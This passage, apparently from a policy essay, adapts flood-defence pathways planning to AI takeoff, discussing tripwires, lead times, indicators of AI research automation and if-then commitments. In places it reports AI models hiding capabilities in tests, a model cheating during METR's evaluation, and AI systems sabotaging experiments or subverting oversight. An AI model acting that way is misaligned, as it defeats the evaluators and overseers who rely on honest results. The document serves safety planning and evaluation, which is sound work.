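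A planner using the method goes through these steps:

1. Find the conditions under which the present policy stops meeting its objective. Haasnoot calls this an adaptation tipping point.
2. List the policies that could take over, and find the tipping point of each.
3. Choose a signpost that shows how close the present policy is to its tipping point.
4. Estimate the lead time of the next policy, and set the trigger for starting it that much earlier.
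5. Draw a map of which policies remain available after each step and which ones it rules out.

A signpost is the same thing as an indicator, and a trigger is the same thing as a tripwire.

The finished map looks like a metro map. In one of Haasnoot's examples, drought makes a river too shallow for the large ships that use it. Shipping companies could switch to small ships, which should cope for the next hundred years. Or they could use medium-sized ships and dredge heavily, but they would need to change again after a while. Haasnoot recommends the method for decisions that are expensive, long-lasting and hard to reverse, but not for every decision.

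### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used this kind of planning for its flood defences. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected central London since the 1980s against storm surges so large that they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Its designers planned for conditions up to 2030. Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* explains how the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, worked out what should come next. The investment could reach £9 billion and would be hard to reverse, and climate scientists could not give reliable probabilities for water levels in 2100.

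The planners therefore started with the defences. They took 90 cm as the most likely increase in extreme water levels by 2100, and 4.2 metres as a deliberately pessimistic upper limit. Improving the existing barrier would be enough for a rise of about 2.3 metres. A rise of 4.2 metres would require a barrage, a permanent dam with locks for ships. At 5 metres, it would be difficult to keep protecting London in its present form, and people might have to leave some areas. Later research reduced the upper limit to 2.7 metres, but this did not change what the agency needed to do first, because raising existing walls made sense in every scenario and left all the larger projects possible.

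The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports on ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the number of people at risk, and public attitudes to flooding. The agency checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. One indicator is how often the Thames Barrier closes. If it closed more than about 50 times a year on average, engineers would have too little time to maintain it. The walls upstream have to be raised before then so that the barrier can stay open during more high tides.

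According to GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024), a major change to the Thames defences has a lead time of 20 to 30 years. The first full review moved several deadlines, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
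| Raise the walls downstream | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The monitoring report had already suggested that the upstream walls might need raising sooner, because the agency was now using a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting level for spring tides. The agency still expects the present barrier to give enough protection until 2070, but it brought the barrier decision forward because it now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. For the same reason, planning of the downstream walls had to start between 2025 and 2030 rather than in 2035. A planner can run short of time even if the danger arrives when expected, because the response may take longer than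 planned.

Planners can also convert the lead time into a water level. Between 1990 and 2018, the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by 3.6 mm a year, a rate that would add 11 cm in 30 years. The agency's higher projection is a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, which averages about 10.5 mm a year, or 31 cm in 30 years. If the sea keeps rising at the recent rate, the trigger should be 11 cm below the level at which the barrier becomes inadequate, but at the faster rate it should be 31 cm below. This calculation is rough, but it shows why planners need to track how fast an indicator is moving as well as its level.

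The barrier closures show how easily an indicator can mislead. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but it closed more than five times in only eight of the years up to 2020, and the agency found no statistically significant increase. A tripwire set at 50 closures in a single year would have caused a false alarm. The agency avoids this by applying its limit to an average.

Keeping options open also has a downside. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Until the agency chooses, it needs rights to the land for all of them, in an area where land is in high demand. The planners had earlier decided against one of the options, storing flood water on marshes.

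Nobody has yet had to commit billions of pounds to a new barrier, which would be the plan's hardest test. Evidence about the method elsewhere is also limited. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) cite an earlier finding that researchers had done very little to evaluate how useful these pathways are to decision-makers. Haasnoot and colleagues have since examined 238 papers. According to Maven's Notebook, about 70 percent of the work they reviewed included a case study, and about 40 percent of those cases informed real policy. This shows that officials are willing to use the pathways, but not that they will act in time when a trigger requires something expensive.

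### The same template for an AI developer

The European Union's AI Act shows what can happen when a plan depends on an assumption that fails. The original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, point out that general-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because other people build the risky applications on top of them. Legislators could add rules for these models only because they were still negotiating the law when the models became popular.

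The Act now presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Reuel and Undheim object that the law does not specify what evidence should trigger a review of this threshold, even though better algorithms could produce the same abilities with less computing. The European Commission can amend the threshold, but it is not required to do so in response to any particular measurement.

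Reuel and Undheim want regulators to borrow from environmental management and revise AI rules repeatedly as they learn. Some contributors to online AI safety forums have proposed going further and simulating thousands of possible futures to find the conditions in which a policy fails. Little has come of this so far, and no government or AI company appears to have published a pathways map for takeoff speed. Companies' frontier safety policies already contain tripwires and responses, so turning them into such a map would mainly mean adding the assumptions and lead times.

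Here is how part of such a plan might look for an AI developer, with invented numbers:

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Response | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can check the code that AI writes | Share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch | Below 90 percent | Limit the number of AI-written changes per day | 2 weeks |
| Models show their full ability in tests | Rise in scores after engineers train a model to try harder | 10 percentage points | Stop relying on those tests and assume the model is more capable | 1 month |
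| Each model is only slightly better than the last | Gap between predicted and actual scores on private research tasks | Twice the usual error | Keep the model out of AI research until outside testers have examined it | 2 months |
| Thieves cannot copy the model's weights | Break-in attempts by hired hackers | One success | Move the weights to a more secure data centre | 18 months |

Which responses can wait depends on their lead times. The company can limit AI-written code within two weeks, so it can wait for the trigger unless takeoff is extremely fast. But if it also waits to start the data centre, and the hired hackers first succeed on the day a one-year takeoff begins, the building will be ready six months after the takeoff has ended. The company should therefore start on the data centre now, or at least on the slowest parts, such as obtaining a site and a power supply. It should also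 question its own estimates of lead times. Two months for outside testing may be realistic if the testers already have contracts and access, but not if lawyers still have to negotiate them.

The company also has to work out which responses each step rules out. If it dismisses the engineers who can work without AI, for example, it can no longer switch off its AI agents without stopping most of its work. Keeping those engineers costs money every month, much as the Thames planners have to pay for land they may never use.

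### A plan or a playbook

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, doubts that reducing the risk from AI requires a single plan. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he says a plan is appropriate when failure is almost certain unless several things go right, as when someone starts a company. He thinks there is a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing, but that this chance is too low. He therefore prefers a playbook, meaning a set of measures that each improve the odds.

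The playbook covers alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and building a successful and careful AI company. Karnofsky discloses a conflict of interest about the last of these because he is married to Anthropic's president. The more any one measure succeeds, the more it should help, even if people neglect the others. For example, a voluntary safety standard full of loopholes could still bring bad publicity to a company that releases a model it cannot show to be safe, and security that delays a model's theft by only a few months could make a large difference.

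Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. If a plan has four steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of success, the plan has only a 24 percent chance of working. If a playbook has four measures that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, together they remove 59 percent of it. If one fails completely, the other three still remove 49 percent.

This arithmetic assumes that each measure works without the others, and many of Karnofsky's critics would disagree with that. Protecting a model from thieves does little good, for instance, if the model is trying to take over and its owner cannot tell. The parts of a hedge also depend on one another, so they need a plan. But better security is worth having whether or not any model reaches the tripwire, so a developer can use a playbook to choose what to do now and a pathways map to prepare for later.

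A playbook also lacks deadlines. Karnofsky suggests trying several measures and doing more of whatever works, but finding out what works takes time. He accepts that there could be only months between roughly human-level AI and far more capable systems, and hopes that the human-level systems could do a lot of safety work in that time. A developer relying on this would still need to know the lead time for setting up that work.

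### How AI differs from the sea

Sea level is unusually easy to plan around. At Southend it rose by about 15 cm between 1911 and 2018, so the Environment Agency misses little by checking its indicators every five years. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling every four months. If that continued for five years, the length would double 15 times, growing more than 30,000-fold. An AI developer would therefore have to check its indicators at least with every new model, and probably during training too.

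The sea could also rise suddenly if Antarctica lost ice much faster than expected. The Thames planners tested their decisions against an extreme scenario and found that they could leave the expensive choices until later, because London already had very good protection. The world has no comparable protection from a fast takeoff. In the worked example, strict limits became the best choice when the assumed loss from a fast takeoff was much larger, so an extreme scenario can change what an AI planner should do now.

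Very rapid change can also make a pathways map less useful. Maven's Notebook describes how planners in Cebu, a water-short city in the Philippines, compared new dams, wells and other sources. They found that under severe climate change they might need every source before the end of the decade, so there was little point in planning when to switch from one to another. They could start with whatever gave the most water for the money. A government that expects a takeoff of a few months might also end up with a list of things to do immediately.

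AI progress is also harder to measure than sea level, because companies respond to thresholds. Reuel and Undheim expect some developers to keep a model's training compute just below the EU's threshold, or to split one model into several products that each stay under it. Developers also control most of the evidence about their unreleased models, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Private tests and several different indicators can make evasion harder, but a planner cannot be as confident in this evidence as in a century of tide records.

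Nobody can calculate how capable an AI has to be before human oversight stops working, in the way that engineers can calculate how high water must be to come over a wall. Reeder and Ranger similarly did not know the limits of the estuary's ecosystems. They recommend assuming a threshold, challenging it with further research, and adjusting the map. An AI developer can do the same, but it should leave a wide margin because it may have only a few months to discover that its first guess was wrong.

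AI is easier to plan for than sea-level rise in one important way, because a developer can stop training more capable models while it finishes a protection, whereas London cannot hold back the sea for the 30 years it takes to build a new barrier. If the developer in the table can pause within a day, it needs a day's warning before it reaches the danger, rather than 18 months'. Pausing helps much less if competitors keep going or if the developer's existing model is already dangerous.

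## Choosing what to watch: indicators that AI is automating AI research

The most useful signposts for a pathways map of takeoff speed concern AI research itself, because a fast takeoff would probably begin inside the companies that build AI, before its effects were very visible in the rest of the economy. Anthropic's engineers already add eight times as much code as they used to, and a measure of OpenAI's training progress has been improving seven times faster than before. But neither figure means that AI is progressing seven or eight times as fast, and a planner who read them that way could switch plans much too early.

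### Time saved, output and progress

People who say that AI is speeding up research may mean that it saves time on tasks, that researchers get more done, or that AI is progressing faster. Large time savings on tasks may speed up AI progress only slightly.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, half of it on code and half on choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. An AI tool then halves the time the coding takes. The same work now fits into 30 hours, so the researcher gets a third more done. If a typical project used to take ten weeks, with six for the researchers' work and four for running experiments on the company's computers, the six weeks shrink to four and a half and the project now takes eight and a half. Doubling the speed of coding has made the company's projects only 18 percent faster.

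| What AI does | Researcher's output | Pace of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the time coding takes | 1.33 times | 1.18 times |
| Makes coding instant | 2 times | 1.43 times |
| Makes all the researcher's work instant | No limit | 2.5 times |

Even if the researchers' own work took no time, the company in the example would still have to wait four weeks for its experiments, so automation does not necessarily make research much faster. That wait could shrink if researchers found training methods that need less computing power, perhaps with AI's help. A company can also speed up by buying more chips while AI does no more of the research than before, so a faster pace does not prove that AI is automating the work.

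Researchers' estimates of the time AI saves them can be too high because they may include tasks that nobody would have done without AI. If AI takes five minutes to draw a chart that would have taken two hours by hand, the researcher may report saving almost two hours, even though nobody would have bothered to draw it by hand.

In July, METR (2026) collected some of the real figures. Researchers estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model and about twofold in a METR study, and both reports urge great caution. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is a more objective measure, but METR considers it hard to convert into research productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in another of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding tools have more than doubled an individual researcher's output.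 Even if Kwa is right, doubling every researcher's output in the example above would speed up projects by only 43 percent.

### Four kinds of measurement

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for tracking all this. They sort them into controlled experiments on AI systems, surveys of researchers, operational records of daily work, and organisational figures such as spending and staff numbers. These eight are probably the most useful for somebody worried about takeoff speed:

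| Indicator | Leads or lags | Who can see it | How it misleads | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks (experiment) | Leads | Anyone who can use the model | Tests are tidier than real research | Train on similar tasks, or keep the best model private |
| Work done with and without AI (experiment) | Leads slightly | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen | Pick tasks that give the answer it wants |
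| Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up (survey) | Moves with automation | The company | People misjudge how fast they work | Publish only the convenient surveys |
| How researchers spend their time (operational) | Moves with automation | The company | Software cannot see people thinking | Relabel activities |
| Faults in AI-written work that got past review (operational) | Lags | The company | Some faults surface months later | Define a fault narrowly |
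| Share of computing power used by internal AI agents (organisational) | Moves with automation | The company, and outsiders very roughly | More efficient agents need less computing | Classify the agents' work as something else |
| Computing as a share of research spending (organisational) | Lags | The company, and sometimes investors | Chip prices also change it | Move costs between budgets |
| Actions AI may take without approval (organisational) | Leads slightly | The company | Staff may approve everything without looking | Write strict rules and grant exceptions |

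Computing's share of research spending can be a misleading indicator because it can rise even when AI is doing no more research than before. If a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers and everything else, computing makes up 80 percent of the total. If chip prices double and the company buys the same amount of computing, the share rises to 89 percent.

Staff numbers, another of the 14 metrics, are even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable just before full automation, because AI raises the productivity of the work that only they can do. A company about to automate its research might therefore still be hiring, even though automation might be expected to reduce staff.

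Several of the metrics concern oversight rather than speed. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it by giving them better review tools. Chan and colleagues would worry most about combinations, such as a company that lets AI influence more of its important decisions while finding more faults in AI-written work. They also recommend comparing safety teams with other teams. A company whose AI triples the output of its capabilities researchers without raising that of its safety researchers is in more danger than one whose AI doubles the output of both.

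### Leading and lagging indicators

An indicator leads or lags a particular event, here the point at which AI starts to make AI progress much faster. Test scores lead because a model has to be able to do research before a company can reorganise its work around it. Researchers' timesheets change as the reorganisation happens, and annual accounts show it afterwards. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag, so there may be much less time to respond once the numbers look worrying.

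They also warn that the relationship between automation and progress may be far from linear. If AI did almost all the work of research but people still chose its direction, progress would be limited by how fast those people could decide. Automating that last step could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics. By the simple formula 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of work automated, going from 95 to 99 percent automation makes a project five times as fast, though the measured share rises by only four percentage points.

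A planner therefore has to track each of the last few tasks that humans still do, instead of relying on an average. Tests give the earliest evidence about these tasks, but they are also the least representative of a company's real work.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known test result of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. There are more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then attempts each one six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

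P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the agent succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of 10 hours, so a developer that needs reliable work should pay attention to the shorter figure.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, rather than how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the human times are for somebody new to a project, such as a freelancer, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day's work by an experienced employee. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always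 succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In early 2026, models began to exceed what the tests could measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. In January, Cotra had expected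 a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

The exact figures depend on choices that have little to do with AI. When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent. METR also found that errors in the human completion times might be inflating the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out anything from zero to 60 percent. A planner should give more weight to the trend than to any single model's score.

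A bigger problem is that a computer can check the answers to METR's original tasks, and developers can train models especially well on such tasks. METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for takeoff because choosing a research direction, possibly the last step that people will do, also requires judgement. METR found that even in ordinary programming, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

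*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so benchmarks don't give a dependable 18 months' warning of what AI will be able to do in real work. Even if the gap were constant, a company in a fast takeoff could make those 18 months of progress in much less time.

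METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, and outsiders usually don't learn the result until the model is released. That delay hardly matters if takeoff lasts years, but it could use up most of the warning time if takeoff lasts eight weeks.

### Trials with software developers

Randomised trials measure how much AI helps people, which scores on tests of AI working alone do not show. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed the reduction had been 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer with AI.

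That result is too old to describe today's models, but it is still the best reason to doubt researchers' estimates of their own speed-up. By February 2026, METR (2026) had newer data suggesting that recent models were making developers considerably faster. It had also stopped trusting the trial method, because many developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks rather than risk having to work without AI.

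This can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer enters only the unaffected tasks in the trial, the measured benefit will be zero. The refusals suggest that people value the tools but don't show how much. As an alternative, METR has studied 5,305 records of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, hoping to find at least an upper limit on the time saved.

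Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people working alone, AI working alone, and people and AI working together. If the mixed teams do best, people are still contributing. If AI alone does just as well as the mixed teams, people may no longer be needed for that kind of work, and a company could automate it soon. These comparisons are expensive because they need skilled volunteers, and they measure only the chosen tasks. A trial that found a fourfold speed-up in coding would not show whether AI progress had become four times as fast or only slightly faster.

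### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being informative once most models get nearly full marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, deals with this by combining many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. There were 37 according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

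where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. It estimates all of these together from the published results. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50 percent. With *a* set to 1, raising *C* by one unit brings the score to 73 percent, and raising it by another brings it to 88. Epoch can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the two.

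Epoch then rescales the results so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. The best score rose at about 9 points a year between o3 and GPT-5, and at about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A few months of scores are not enough to tell whether this apparent acceleration is real. The bottom of Epoch's interval for GPT-5.4 Pro is 156.1, which would reduce the second rate to less than 11 points a year.

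Using a longer record, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four capability measures and tested how well each one predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd notes that Epoch dates the faster trend to early 2024, when AI was doing much less of the research than it does now. Progress can evidently speed up because people have a good idea, so the next acceleration won't necessarily be a sign of recursive self-improvement.

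The size of an index point, like that of an IQ point, also depends on how the statisticians built the scale, so ten points near the top may not represent the same improvement as ten near the bottom. Planners should also be careful about treating the index and METR's time horizon as independent evidence. Both depend on tests that people chose partly because AI could nearly pass them, so a flaw in that selection could distort both trends.

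### Pretraining loss

One way to avoid depending on such tests is to look at the loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. If the model always gives the right continuation a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which here is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely options.

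In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), even though it might help competitors. Cotra and Denain analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

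The change is large, but its cause is in dispute. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the change as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people had done much of the work earlier. A catch-up would be temporary, while an acceleration driven by AI might continue, so the next few models should provide better evidence than the past ones. Ord worries that the bend in the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), considers this unlikely, but possible because OpenAI used a small sample of text.

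Pretraining loss also leaves out what developers do to a model afterwards, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone watching only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) finds something similar in models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent.

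The opposite can also happen, and apparently did in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend but Epoch's index and METR's capability index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If that is right, the indexes might not fully reflect better pretraining. But the indexes would also disagree with the loss figures if those figures exaggerated the acceleration.

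In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Comparing the levels of the two companies' curves is risky, because differences in training data and in how text is divided into pieces can change the result. The shape of each curve is more informative. However, a company that wanted to make its progress look slower could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or measure the loss on a sample where its models improve slowly. Loss is still a good leading indicator inside a company, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be before the rest of its training begins.

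### Why economic data moves late

A takeoff will be well under way by the time it shows up in national statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* follows 12 economic series, most of them chosen because AI-driven explosive growth should eventually raise them. They include output growth, productivity, interest rates, electricity generation, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. For each series, the lab estimates the range of values it would expect if nothing had changed since 2010. A value above 80 percent of that range counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one above 95 percent as strong evidence.

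Seven of the series are neutral, three show mild evidence and two show strong evidence. The lab sees no decisive sign of takeoff. Each of the 12 series has a one-in-five chance of passing the 80 percent mark by luck, so two or three should pass it by luck alone. The two with strong evidence, the capital share and the share of business assets made up of software and research, have been rising since long before today's AI.

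The tracker also averages each series over a year, which prevents false alarms but delays real ones. If growth jumped from 2 percent to 10 percent, the average would be only 4 percent after the first quarter. A longer delay comes before that, because companies have to build new AI into their work before it affects output. If research inside one laboratory became ten times as fast tomorrow, the tracker might show no change for a year.

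Economic data can still serve as a check for planners who rely too much on test scores. If time horizons rise tenfold a year for several years and productivity doesn't move, the tests are probably measuring something less useful than they seem to. Market prices may react sooner than national accounts. Todd suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if better algorithms increase the value of each chip faster than manufacturers can expand supply. But it would also rise if ordinary customers wanted more AI.

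### What disclosure laws and embedded evaluators would add

Companies hold most of the evidence that would distinguish between these explanations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Outsiders can learn about a company's procedures from these descriptions, but they don't get regular figures on how much research AI is doing. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used in training, but outsiders can learn little from this about what AI agents do inside the company after training.

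Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for AI companies. They suggest that companies first report how they divide their computing power, how much of their research spending goes on computing, how AI contributes to important decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process, for example by sabotaging an experiment. Confidentiality would make companies more willing to cooperate, since this information could reveal their strategy to competitors or their weaknesses to attackers.

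One proposal is to combine the reports into an industry average. This protects companies, but it could hide the beginning of a takeoff. If one company out of five is moving five times as fast as before and the others haven't changed, the average speed-up is only 1.8 times. A government could publish the average, but it should look at each company's figures.

Companies may also understate automation if they fear a high figure will lead to regulation. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside expert with access to a company's staff, data and unreleased models, can check for this. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, for example, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review made deliberate underperformance look unlikely, but also caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI's answers to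 a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading.

An evaluator with access to a company's evidence may still be unable to publish it or to tell what it shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers, but METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, even to people who had seen all of it. An embedded evaluator is therefore most useful when the law guarantees that at least one government official can read the full report.

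### Which indicators to choose

An indicator is worth collecting only if some result would change the plan, so a short list that people act on is better than a dashboard of 40 charts. The indicators should also draw on different kinds of evidence. Suppose each of three indicators would detect 70 percent of fast takeoffs and raise a false alarm in 20 percent of slow ones. If their errors are independent, a planner who reacts only when at least two signal a fast takeoff will catch 78 percent of fast takeoffs, with false alarms in about 10 percent of slow ones. In the government's worked example, this reduces the expected loss from 33.7 to 30.4, before counting the cost of the extra measurements. If all three indicators depend on the same benchmarks, they will tend to be wrong together, and most of the improvement will disappear.

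An outsider, such as a journalist or a foundation, could follow METR's time horizon and judgement tasks, the loss curves companies publish, and the price of computing power. The time horizon shows whether AI can do longer research tasks, and the judgement tasks show whether it still needs people to direct it. The loss curves would reveal an improvement in basic training that benchmarks had missed. The price of computing power is useful because no single company can easily fake it.

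A company can see much more, and needs indicators that staff can update within days. It should track each new model's loss against its forecast, the share of computing power used by internal AI agents, how researchers divide their time, and how many deliberately planted faults get past review. A model that is better than forecast is the earliest warning. The agents' share of computing power and the researchers' use of time show whether the company is handing its work over to AI, and the planted faults show whether people can still check that work. Planted faults are better for this than ordinary ones because the company knows how many there are and doesn't have to wait months to discover them.

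A government mainly needs information that companies would not otherwise reveal. Each developer should report how it divides its computing power, which actions its AI systems may take without approval, and any attempts by those systems to subvert research. The computing figures are hard to falsify for long because they have to fit the company's electricity use and chip purchases. A change in permissions can come before a change in how research is done, and a subversion attempt may call for action even if takeoff is slow. An embedded evaluator should check a sample of the reports and run private tests of judgement on unreleased models. Quarterly reports would be enough for a takeoff lasting years, but one lasting eight weeks could begin and end between two reports. The government should also require a report within days whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable model in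 its own research.

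## Setting tripwires and writing if-then commitments

A government that learns of a powerful new model within days still has to decide how to respond. If-then commitments settle this in advance. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains how they work in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A complete commitment includes a tripwire, a test that is easier to run and shows when a model is getting close to the tripwire, the required protections, and a rule for what happens if those protections are not ready.

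### Advice on weapons

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to, so a model that supplied the expertise could greatly increase the number of possible attackers. The tripwire is the ability to give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that the novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

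The most direct test would be to give such people the model and count how many succeed, but nobody could do this safely. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to attempt equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless organism, some with the model's help and some without, though this is still slow and expensive. In a quicker approach, a human expert plays the part of the AI in an online chat with novices. Researchers find out where the novices need the most help and turn those conversations into questions for each new model.

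Tests that are easy to run are informative mainly when a model fails them. A model that can't answer test questions about weapons is very unlikely to be able to replace an expert, but one that can answer them may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore also recommends designing a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, this might test whether the model can guide an amateur through an entire safe task of similar difficulty. If a model passes, no harder practical test remains to rule out the danger, so the developer should act as if the model may have reached the tripwire.

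The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that can't do both must not deploy the model or keep a copy. In practice, it would probably have to pause when the early tests showed the model getting close to the tripwire, since otherwise it might finish a model it had promised not to store.

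Many dangers don't require an if-then commitment. If a protection is quick and cheap, a developer can simply adopt it. Acting beforehand is also less important if people could adapt after the first incidents, as banks might with AI-assisted fraud. Karnofsky looks for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion.

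### The same commitment for AI research

Karnofsky also proposes a tripwire for AI research. A model would reach it by doing all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar cost, or by making AI progress dramatically faster than it was from 2022 to 2024. Those teams probably had no more than a few hundred people each, and Karnofsky estimates that such a model could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of people.

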